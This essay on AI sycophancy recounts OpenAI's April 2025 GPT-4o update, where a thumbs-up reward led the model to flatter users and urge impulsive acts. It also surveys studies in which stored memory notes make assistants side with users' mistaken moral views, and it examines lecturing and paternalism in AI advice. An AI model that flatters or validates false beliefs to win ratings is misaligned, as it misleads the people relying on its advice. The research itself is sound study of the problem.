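In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28.

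The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Even a reward with a fairly small weight can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correcting answer 0.1 higher than an agreeing one, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 0.3 higher. With β at 0.1 and only the main signal, an assistant that initially agreed 50% of the time would end up agreeing 27% of the time. If the thumbs made up 30% of the reward, the agreeing answer would score 0.02 higher overall, and the assistant would end up agreeing 55% of the time.

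OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Before the release, some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

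The episode fits the mathematical account but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't want to drop user feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it promised that concerns about a model's behavior could block a release even when user trials look good. It also said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

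### What people enjoy and what they learn from

If users simply wanted agreement, a company that supplied it would be serving them well. In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Hall and Hart tested what people get from agreement. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that was on their mind and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings.

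People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts more deeply. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

Lee points out that the experiment measured people's sense of having learned, not whether they made better decisions, and that it covered one conversation on one kind of problem. Longer messages are also hard to interpret, since people write more when they have to defend themselves. Lee reports no effect sizes, so "about the same" may hide some real differences. Even so, training only on enjoyment would favor a different chatbot than training on what people thought they had learned. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the approving AI more, and they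 warn that this gives companies a reason to leave sycophancy in place.

Continued use isn't a reliable sign of approval either, because use changes what people prefer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. Two of the experiments then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Both the AI and the human listeners were instructed to be supportive.

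Participants rated the AI clearly above the human listeners only if they had asked for an AI. An automated comparison found no difference in how much empathy the AI showed to people who had wanted it and people who hadn't, so the ratings probably differed because of how people received its responses. People who chose the AI mostly did so because they expected it to judge them less, though they thought a human would be slightly more supportive.

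Afterward, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues interpret this mainly as evidence that exposure to AI draws people toward it. But before the conversations, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI, so the AI group barely changed while the human group moved about 17 points toward people. Participants in the human group had also found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected. Sam may be avoiding the cousin because Sam, too, expects more judgment than the cousin would show.

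The researchers also ran a longer study with OpenAI, which gives better evidence of a pull toward AI. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end, but people who were already warming to the AI may have drawn more validation from it. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom participants turned to in their own lives.

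### The argument for reflective endorsement

Many people who write about AI advice think an assistant should aim at reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would approve of after calm thought with the relevant facts, as opposed to what they ask for now. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. An assistant should serve the user's interests as the user sees them, and not impose its own or its developer's idea of a good life.
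2. What a person wants while asking can differ from what they would want after calm thought with the relevant facts.
3. When the two differ, the considered view is the better guide to the person's interests.
4. People who are deceiving themselves are often in this position, because they want an answer they wouldn't approve of if they saw why they wanted it.
5. So an assistant should give the answer the user would endorse on reflection, even if another answer would get a higher rating.

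Some evidence supports premise 2. For example, some Germans worded their questions about nuclear power neutrally so that ChatGPT wouldn't just agree with them.

The argument relies mostly on premise 3. The philosopher Peter Railton defended a version of it in the 1980s, proposing that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want for them as they actually are. This view is attractive because calm and information remove only what the person would themselves count as a mistake. At two in the morning, Sam wants to hear that the sister is overreacting. After sleeping and rereading her messages, Sam might wish somebody had mentioned the car before Sam phoned her.

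But calm thought isn't always wiser. The woman whose husband has taken her bank card may see her situation most clearly when she is angry, and talk herself out of that view once she calms down. The premise is safer if it relies more on the facts than on calm.

The conclusion still leaves room for one-sided answers and comfort. A debater who asks for one side of a motion would endorse getting only that side. Many people who want comfort after a terrible day would also endorse getting it, and Lee rightly notes that a chatbot that began by disputing what they said could be accurate but cruel.

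### Nobody can observe it

An assistant can read Sam's request but can't know what Sam would think next week. Developers have millions of ratings but no direct record of anyone's considered judgment. In practice, "reflective endorsement" may therefore mean whatever developers guess users would endorse.

Developers can at least collect better evidence than an instant thumbs-up. They could ask people to rate the same answer again two weeks later, or after reading the other person's account. They could also ask people in advance how frank they want an assistant to be. Even a modest shift in ratings would matter a great deal. If raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on the spot but only 45% of the time later, the later ratings would give the other answer the higher reward. In the earlier example, training on the later ratings would leave the assistant agreeing 12% of the time instead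 of 88%.

A later rating is useful only if the user has learned the missing facts in the meantime, as Sam might by talking to the sister. If an answer has convinced Sam that the money was a gift, Sam will probably still approve of it in two weeks, much as Claude's users gave good ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs. The 28-day study also suggests that after a month of personal conversations, a survey will partly measure the effect of those conversations. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because people also have to estimate what a friend would want on reflection, but it is a good reason for an assistant to treat its estimate as uncertain.

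### It invites paternalism

Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can end up ignoring, and even coercing, the actual person in the name of that self. If an assistant declined to list Sam's reasons for waiting because it decided a wiser Sam wouldn't want them, that would be a mild case of this. If assistants did the same with a billion users, a few companies would also have a lot of influence over what counts as wise.

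Defenders can reply that the standard is the user's own and includes the wish to have one's choices respected. On reflection, few people would want an assistant that second-guessed every request, but most would probably accept one that did what they asked and mentioned an important fact they had left out. A user who says "I know this is one-sided and I want it anyway" has already reflected to some extent.

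Giving people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to decide which of their wants to measure. OpenAI made such a decision when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's reward, and the updated model urged some people to act on impulse. These arguments are much stronger reasons to add information than to withhold help, because withholding help does the user more harm if the assistant has misjudged what they would want.

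### Some illusions help people

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about their future. They thought these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively. If they were right, an assistant that corrected every flattering belief could do harm, and even the sycophantic chatbots that raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy might have helped those people.

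Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in 1994 that much of the evidence didn't show illusions, because researchers had rarely compared people's beliefs with an independent measure of the truth. Where researchers have made such comparisons, the benefits of illusions look mixed. Delroy Paulhus (1998) followed students in discussion groups that met for seven weeks. Those inclined to overrate themselves made a good first impression, but by the end the others viewed them unfavorably. People can feel good about themselves without being good company, and Sam's problem is with a sister who has known Sam for life.

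Reflective endorsement can allow for an illusion that helps. People can't adopt a belief they recognize as false, but they can agree in advance to being encouraged. A runner may want to hear at mile 20 that she looks strong, and be glad of it afterward whether or not it was true. It is much harder to imagine Sam, with all the facts, being glad that an assistant had helped with the gift theory, especially since the sister would lose out.

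Encouragement may be least risky after someone has made a decision. In later work, Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer (1995) found that people who were still weighing whether to pursue a goal showed fewer positive illusions than people planning how to carry out a decision they had made. Sam is still weighing when to repay the money and so needs an accurate view of the loan.

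## Stored memory and the story a person prefers about themselves

Sam's view of the loan depends partly on what Sam remembers about it, and people don't remember their own lives neutrally. In a 1980 article, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald compared the self to a totalitarian state that rewrites its history. He collected evidence that people remember themselves as more central to events than they were, take more credit for successes than blame for failures, and often misremember their old opinions as matching their new ones.

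Memory can also exaggerate change when a person wants to have changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study-skills course that did little for their grades. Afterward, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them before the course, so the course seemed to have worked. Students still on the waiting list showed no such bias.

People sometimes prefer an unflattering story about themselves. In his research on "self-verification", William Swann found that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is negative. In one study, married people with a low opinion of themselves were more committed to spouses who shared it. Someone who thinks "I always get the blame in this family" may therefore welcome having that confirmed.

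Dan McAdams, another psychologist, argues that people give their lives some unity and purpose by combining such memories and beliefs into a self-narrative, a story about who they are and why they acted as they did. Many of the Americans he studied told stories of redemption, in which something bad leads to something good. Sam might come to describe the quarrel over the loan as finally standing up to a controlling sister, and the holiday as a step toward independence.

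Other people usually make such stories harder to maintain, because they remember the same events differently. An assistant with persistent memory (notes or past conversations stored for use in later sessions) mostly has the user's version of those events.

### How a complaint becomes a background fact

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe how a typical memory system extracts short notes from conversations, retrieves them later and inserts them into the prompt, the text a model reads before answering. Suppose Sam writes one night, "My sister is so controlling, she wants to know where every dollar went." The assistant replies that she may be upset because half the money went on a holiday. The system might then handle Sam's complaint as follows:

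1. **Extraction:** A model looks through the conversation for facts that could be useful later and writes "User's sister is controlling about money."
2. **Storage:** The system saves this note alongside others, such as Sam's job and nut allergy.
3. **Retrieval:** Six weeks later, the sister asks Sam to pay in advance for half of their mother's birthday dinner, and Sam asks the assistant how to reply. The system searches for notes about the sister and finds this one.
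4. **Insertion:** The system places the note above Sam's question, in a list of facts about the user.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), widely used assistants often insert all of a user's notes at the start of every conversation instead of searching them.

By the fourth step, the loan, the holiday and the assistant's own reply have disappeared, and nothing shows that Sam gave the description of the sister during a quarrel. The description is now recorded as a fact, like the nut allergy. The assistant may advise Sam to set boundaries with a controlling sister, and Sam may take this as a second opinion.

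In an earlier example, Sam started 30% sure that the sister was overreacting, and a well-informed friend's agreement multiplied the odds by four. If three later answers mention how controlling she is, and Sam gives each one as much weight as the friend's agreement, Sam's confidence rises from 30% to about 96%. But the only evidence behind all three is one complaint from Sam.

This also complicates the definition of an accomplice, which requires signs of self-deception in the conversation. The conversation about the dinner contains none, because the memory system didn't save them six weeks earlier. It makes more sense to judge the assistant and its memory system together. Otherwise, a developer could keep an assistant from counting as an accomplice by having it leave the signs out of its summaries.

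### Notes compared with the full conversation

Bensal and colleagues tested whether this loss of context changes a model's answers. They had language models play out conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view and an assistant politely corrects it. In 200 of these, the mistake was about a moral question on which most people agree. The researchers then asked a model which of two actions was right, giving it either the full conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it.

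The table shows how often models switched to the user's wrong answer on moral questions that they had answered correctly without any context.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
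| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

All five models did much worse with the notes. The effect was far smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from about 1% to between 3% and 4%. One of the fifteen combinations of model and memory system did slightly better with notes than with the full conversation. A note about what the user thinks probably affects a model's answer less when the model has already learned the relevant fact, such as which bases pair up in DNA.

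The notes did the most damage when they left out what the assistant had said. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 switched almost as often when the assistant had criticized the user's moral view (42.1%) as when it had supported it (43.7%). Zep's notes seem to keep more of what the assistant said, and criticism reduced Zep's rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user admitted the mistake before the conversation ended, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Sam's complaint would therefore do little harm if Sam ended by conceding that the sister had a point, but more if Sam rejected the correction, as someone protecting a belief is likely to do.

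Some of the effect comes from how the system presents the text. The switching rate was 12.6% when the researchers put the full conversation before the moral question without comment, and 21.4% when they introduced the same conversation as stored memories.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes per moral question, so the model had almost no information about the user except their mistaken view. Sam's notes would also cover many other subjects.

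### Agents that write their own notes

Some assistants decide for themselves what to save. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, with sixteen models on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a simulated user makes a claim during a short chat. The researchers then delete the chat, keep any notes the assistant wrote, and ask three neutral questions in a new session. Half of the tasks use situations from an online advice forum and treat the top comment as the right view.

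Later answers relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it hadn't. On the advice-forum tasks, the closest to Sam's quarrel, the rates were about 71% and 40%. These rates are high partly because one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. Agents can also fail without a saved note, since a question about the same situation may lead them to the user's view anyway.

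The agents chose what to save, so the comparison isn't a randomized experiment. An agent that readily accepts a claim might be more likely both to save it and to agree with it later. But the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task, and 25 points between runs with the same model and program, so differences between tasks or between models can't explain most of it.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact about the user's background. In 25.0%, it left out who had made the claim. When Mao and colleagues phrased a claim as a passing opinion, Hermes-Agent saved it 23% of the time and OpenClaw 7%. When they phrased the same claim as a method to use in future, Hermes-Agent saved it 57% of the time and OpenClaw 77%. An agent would probably save Sam's complaint about the sister if Sam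 said "From now on, remember that she uses money to control me", but might well not save it if Sam only grumbled about her.

Newer models fail much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But the newest models in four families still relied on the user's claim more often when the agent had saved it (40.8% of answers) than when it hadn't (16.8%).

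### Profiles of the user

Notes can also make a model more agreeable when they are unrelated to the quarrel. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, many about coursework. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and gave it to five models, along with ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

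Without any context, the rate of sycophantic answers was 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 percentage points respectively, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. When the models read the students' conversations instead of the profiles, the first three models' rates rose by only 2 to 12 points, but Llama's rose by 25. GPT 5.1 again showed no significant change.

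The dilemmas weren't the students' own, so the profiles contained no one-sided accounts of them. But the profiles, unlike the conversations, came with an instruction to personalize the answer. That instruction may have caused much of the increase, because a model told to tailor its advice may treat this as a request to be nice.

The personalization experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that the content of a profile matters as well. They gave 14 models questions, each written to draw inappropriate agreement when a particular invented person asked it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. When a long conversation separated the matching profile from the question,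 agreement was only 2 to 4 points higher than with no profile or conversation. A system could therefore reduce the effect somewhat by changing where it inserts a profile. However, the researchers had written each question to suit its person, whereas a real profile would often be irrelevant to what the user asks.

The 200 sycophancy tests in *PersistBench* come closest to self-narrative. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of invented notes and asked questions that called for an objective answer. They identified three common types of failure:

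- **Belief agreement:** the notes contain an opinion, and the model repeats it as if it were correct. Sam's notes might include the view that nobody needs to repay family.
- **Identity validation:** the question invites the model to confirm how users see themselves, for example as the generous one in the family.
- **User expertise:** the model defers to the user's claimed knowledge, such as a few years of working in a bank.

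Failure rates averaged 92% for belief agreement and user expertise, and 95% for identity validation. The median model failed 97.8% of the sycophancy tests, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. These rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and questions that reliably made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three answers failed. A model that gave a bad answer to a question 70% of the time would fail that test about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Turning memory off substantially reduced the failures, so the notes caused many of them.

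It is less clear that people find a personalized answer more convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether an imaginary city should adopt a flood-protection budget that experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts, and for some participants it used examples from their jobs or hobbies. When the tone was neutral, these tailored explanations were less persuasive than plain ones. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds. Using an analogy from someone's job is very different from agreeing with them about their sister, so memory might still make flattery more convincing. But the clearer danger so far is that stored notes change which side the assistant takes.

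### What nobody has tested

Most of these experiments used invented users. Jain and colleagues used real conversations, but they had to build their own simple memory profiles because companies don't offer their consumer apps' memory features through the interfaces researchers use. A company's own system might produce better or worse profiles.

The experiments also measured whether an answer followed a note or found fault with the user, not what happened to the person afterward. Nobody seems to have followed people for months to see whether an assistant's memory makes their story about themselves harder to revise. A company could test this by turning memory off for a random half of a group of volunteers. It could ask each volunteer to describe a family quarrel at the start and again six months later, then compare both accounts with the relative's. If stored notes make a story harder to revise,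 the accounts of people with memory on should move less toward the relative's version.

### How memory could help

Memory could also make self-deception harder. An assistant with good notes could notice, as a friend would, if Sam's story no longer included the holiday. If Sam wrote in March, "I told her I'd pay it back by June," and in May calls the money a present, the assistant could mention the earlier message. The students on the study-skills course might not have misjudged their progress if someone had shown them their original ratings.

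Accurate notes do influence models. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study held the correct moral view, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led the model to correct about 87% of its initial mistakes, though it had made only about ten, so the figure is imprecise. But using notes well doesn't protect a model from being misled by them. In *PersistBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of helpful notes in only 2% of tests, yet it failed 87.5% of the sycophancy tests.

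If Sam's notes describe the sister, a former roommate and the cousin as all having "overreacted" about money, an assistant could also ask whether their complaints have anything in common. But notes are a poor sample of anyone's life. Suppose Sam and the sister talk 100 times in a year and quarrel in 10 of those conversations. If Sam tells the assistant about 8 of the quarrels and 2 of the other conversations, 80% of the notes about her will describe quarrels, though the true rate is 10%. The assistant could easily conclude that she is a difficult person.

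### Better notes and more careful use

The simplest improvement is to record who said something, when, and what the assistant replied. The note about the sister could read, "On March 4, during a dispute about a loan, Sam called the sister controlling. The assistant pointed out that half the money had gone on a holiday." Bensal and colleagues tried something similar by replacing Mem0's notes with short summaries that kept both sides of the conversation. With the summaries, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong moral answer 12.8% of the time, compared with 41.0% with the ordinary notes. It also did slightly better with the summaries on a separate test of remembering facts. However, the method couldn't reconcile old summaries with new information, so it might work less well over months of use.

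Another approach is to warn the model that its notes may contain opinions or mistakes. That lowered the switching rate to 26.5% but slightly worsened factual memory. Mao and colleagues told agents to treat every note as unverified, which reduced failures on same-subject questions from 36.3% to 27.8% with Hermes-Agent. They tested their remedies on only one model, MiniMax-M3.

The timing of a correction also matters. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, users admitted a mistake before the system wrote its notes, and this removed most of the problem. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, users took a claim back after the agent had a chance to save it, and failures fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note itself reduced them to 30.3%. If Sam and the sister make up, Sam may need to tell the assistant to change its notes, which few people would think to do.

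When Pulipaka and colleagues had a second model filter out irrelevant notes, fewer notes turned up in answers on unrelated subjects, but sycophancy hardly changed. That makes sense, because a note calling the sister controlling is relevant to a question about her. A stricter filter, which admitted only notes worded much like the question, reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But it also raised the failure rate on tests that required a helpful note from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had almost stopped using its memory.

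Developers could instead let some notes expire. A complaint made in anger might lapse after a month unless the user repeats it. Applying this rule to every note would be a mistake because it would also delete Sam's promise to pay by June. Letting users edit their notes would help someone correct an unfair description of a relative, but a person protecting a preferred story could keep the complaint and delete the promise.

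For questions such as "Was I wrong?", an assistant could draft one answer with the user's notes and one without. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to detect sycophancy. If the assistant blames the sister only in the draft that uses the notes, it can check which note made the difference. A complaint about her shouldn't change the verdict, but a record of what she and the user agreed probably should. Ignoring memory altogether would be simpler, but the assistant would then miss the agreement as well as the complaint.

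### OpenAI's guidance on memory

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's public rules for its models on October 29, 2026. The new version includes a subsection called "consider context carefully", which explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

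According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is outdated or misread. The model shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, and it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. It should also answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have gotten a better answer without personalization.

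Several of these rules would help Sam. An assistant that followed them might ask whether the trouble over the loan is still going on before mentioning it in an answer about a birthday dinner. If Sam asked why it had called the sister controlling, it would have to explain that the description came from Sam. But distinguishing what a user said from what a model inferred isn't enough, because Sam did say that the sister is controlling. The assistant also needs to distinguish what Sam said from what is true of the sister.

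OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick describes one example in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft message to her colleagues. This case is easy because she would object if it did. Sam, by contrast, would probably be pleased to see the note about the sister used.

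## What lecturing is and why it tends to fail

An assistant that notices Sam making excuses could tell Sam that it is dishonest to borrow money for one thing and spend it on another, and that Sam ought to be ashamed. Lecturing Sam this way would keep the assistant from being an accomplice. But the lecture might not change Sam's mind, and it would be unfair if the assistant had misjudged Sam.

### A definition

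Lecturing, which developers' public rules discourage, is unrequested moral or prudential instruction that treats the user as needing correction. ("Prudential" means concerning the user's own interests, such as health or money.) A full lecture has four features:

1. **It is unrequested.** Sam asked for reasons to wait and got an opinion on Sam's honesty.
2. **It judges the person and not the question.** It is about what kind of sibling Sam is, and leaves aside whether the reasons for waiting are any good.
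3. **It assumes ignorance or a bad motive.** It tells Sam that debts matter, as if Sam didn't know, or that Sam is looking for a way out.
4. **It takes the place of help.** Sam still has no reasons to consider.

A response with only one of these features isn't lecturing. If Sam claims that families usually treat loans as gifts and the assistant says they don't, it is disagreeing with a claim, not judging Sam's character. If a man asks for reasons to skip a check-up and mentions chest pains, telling him that chest pains need prompt attention is unrequested, but it is a relevant warning about a risk he may have misjudged. And if Sam asks "Was I wrong?" and the assistant answers "Yes, I think so, because she lent it for the car", it is giving honest criticism that Sam requested.

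Lecturing also comes in degrees. A good list of reasons followed by three sentences about integrity is a milder lecture than the three sentences alone.

Suppose Sam has mentioned the car repair and the holiday, and asks why repayment can wait. One possible reply is a lecture:

> It's important to be honest with yourself. Your sister lent you that money for a car repair, and you spent half of it on a holiday. Trust is the foundation of every family. Instead of looking for excuses, you should give her a date for repayment.

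Another reply contains the same unwelcome facts and the same advice:

> Waiting is reasonable if paying now would leave you short for rent, or if she doesn't need the money soon. But she lent it for a car repair and half went on a holiday, so she may not accept a delay unless you give her a repayment date.

The first reply implies that Sam is being dishonest, guesses at a motive, and includes a remark about trust that would fit any family. The second uses the holiday to answer the question, since the holiday affects how the sister will react to a delay. That reply would still be useful if Sam had lost a job. Politeness isn't the main difference between the two, because a polite question like "Have you considered whether you're being honest with yourself?" makes the same accusation as the first reply.

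### Reactance

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they become motivated to restore it. They may ignore advice, or do the forbidden thing to show they still can. Brehm called this motivation *reactance*. Researchers usually measure it by asking about anger and negative thoughts toward a message.

In a typical experiment, some people read advice in controlling language ("you must") and others read it in gentler language ("you could consider"). *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) combines the results of 33 studies and finds a correlation of 0.20 between controlling language and reactance. If half the participants read each version, a randomly chosen reader of the controlling version would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the gentler one about 61% of the time, where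 50% would mean no difference.

The effect on persuasion is probably much smaller. Controlling language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If language affected persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between the two would be about 0.21 × −0.23, or −0.05. If we then picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the controlling version would be the more persuaded one about 47% of the time. Even this may overestimate the harm done through anger, because people who already disagree with a message may be angrier about it. Correlations this small don't support the claim in Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a press article about the research, that forceful language drives audiences to do the opposite of what is requested.

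*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another meta-analysis, covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and its results vary widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a summary, reports that the link between reactance and weaker persuasion was consistent but relatively weak. The number of forceful features in a message also didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting every "must" from a lecture may not help much.

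Forceful language sometimes has little effect. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, 1,350 people read messages about organ donation. Threatening language slightly increased their sense that the message threatened their freedom but barely changed their anger.

### Resentment of people who seem morally superior

Most of those messages addressed the general public. A lecture to Sam is about something Sam has done, so it may hurt more. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat-eaters for their opinions of vegetarians to study how people react when they expect moral criticism.

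In the first study, 47 meat-eating students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. But they expected vegetarians to rate the gap at 2.89 points. When the researchers asked for three words about vegetarians, 47% of the students gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (a correlation of −0.52).

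The second study tested whether expecting criticism causes the hostility. The researchers asked a random half of 255 students to think about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians. Their ratings were 0.17 points less favorable than the other students' ratings. The difference is small, but these students had only imagined being criticized.

Their hostility didn't clearly make them more attached to meat. Students who had a chance to put vegetarians down after imagining the criticism supported meat-eating about as much as a separate group who had imagined none. Students who imagined the criticism but didn't have that chance supported it somewhat more. Putting vegetarians down may have reduced the need to defend meat-eating, but Minson and Monin call this explanation speculative, and the comparison group had only 37 people. If it is right, Sam might call the assistant preachy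 and then feel less need to defend the holiday. But there was no sign that imagining the criticism had persuaded anyone.

People seem to resent a moral example most when they have already acted otherwise. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to pick a burglar from a lineup designed to point to the only Black suspect. Observers preferred someone who refused and called the task offensive, but participants who had already accused the suspect disliked that person. Sam has already taken the holiday, so a reply that impresses an outside reader may well annoy Sam. Developers who ask outsiders to grade such replies could therefore misjudge their effect.

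In a review, Monin (2007) lists suspicion, trivialization and rejection as ways people might defuse a moral threat. Sam could decide that the assistant is only protecting its developer, that 2,000 dollars is a trivial sum between siblings, or that software has no business discussing families. It's unclear whether an assistant provokes as much resentment as a person would. Unlike a vegetarian, who has given up meat, an assistant has made no sacrifice, because it never had a holiday to give up. That could make the comparison less painful or the moral tone more irritating.

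### Confrontation in addiction treatment

For several decades, many American addiction counselors used aggressive confrontation to try to break through their clients' self-deception. White and Miller (2007), in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, trace this to a belief that nothing else could overcome an addict's denial. In 1983, for example, colleagues confronted an executive about his drinking. When he tried to deny that he had a problem, a medical director told him to shut up because "alcoholics are liars".

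*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, tested a much milder form. The researchers randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a waiting list or to a two-session check-up with either confrontational or supportive counseling. The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance from clients, and clients who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. The researchers also coded the counselors' behavior from session tapes and found that the more a counselor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65).

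That correlation, the study's best-known result, doesn't come from a randomized comparison. Counselors may have confronted the clients who were most determined to keep drinking, and those clients would probably have drunk more anyway. The researchers also coded several behaviors and singled out the one that predicted drinking, which makes a chance result more likely. With so few clients, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8.

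The randomized comparison points the same way but is weaker evidence. According to White and Miller, clients drank 69% less with the supportive style and 41% less with the confrontational one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

There is better evidence that confrontation causes resistance. White and Miller cite a 1985 study in which counselors raised and lowered the same client's resistance within a session by switching styles. They also review decades of trials and report that none showed confrontational counseling to work. In a trial with 137 older patients in Dallas, an empathic program had more than twice the abstinence rate of a confrontational one. Several other trials found no significant difference, so "rarely helps" describes this evidence better than "backfires". Miller helped create motivational interviewing, a less confrontational method, so he isn't a neutral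 reviewer.

Some of these programs screamed at patients or humiliated them, which no assistant is likely to do to Sam. White and Miller's explanation of how counselors came to believe in denial may be their most useful point for assistants. People get defensive when accused. Counselors who expected denial accused their patients, saw them get defensive, and took it as proof that they had been right. An assistant could make the same mistake if it accused Sam of making excuses and then treated Sam's irritation as a sign of self-deception.

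### How people react to chatbots that correct them

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) is the closest test of a preachy chatbot. In the study, 158 Americans imagined telling a chatbot about an unwise plan, such as having a burger and fries against dietary advice. A blunt chatbot told them what they should not do and what they should do instead. A polite one suggested an alternative. A third seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, with remarks like "a um, perhaps not the most health-conscious choice".

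| Chatbot | Anger (1–7) | Threat to freedom (1–7) | Persuasiveness (1–7) | Said they would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Let disapproval slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% |

People can show reactance to a machine. One participant wanted to stick to the original plan "out of spite". The chatbot that took back its disapproval made people about as angry as the blunt one, which fits the idea that people still notice a judgment when it is worded softly.

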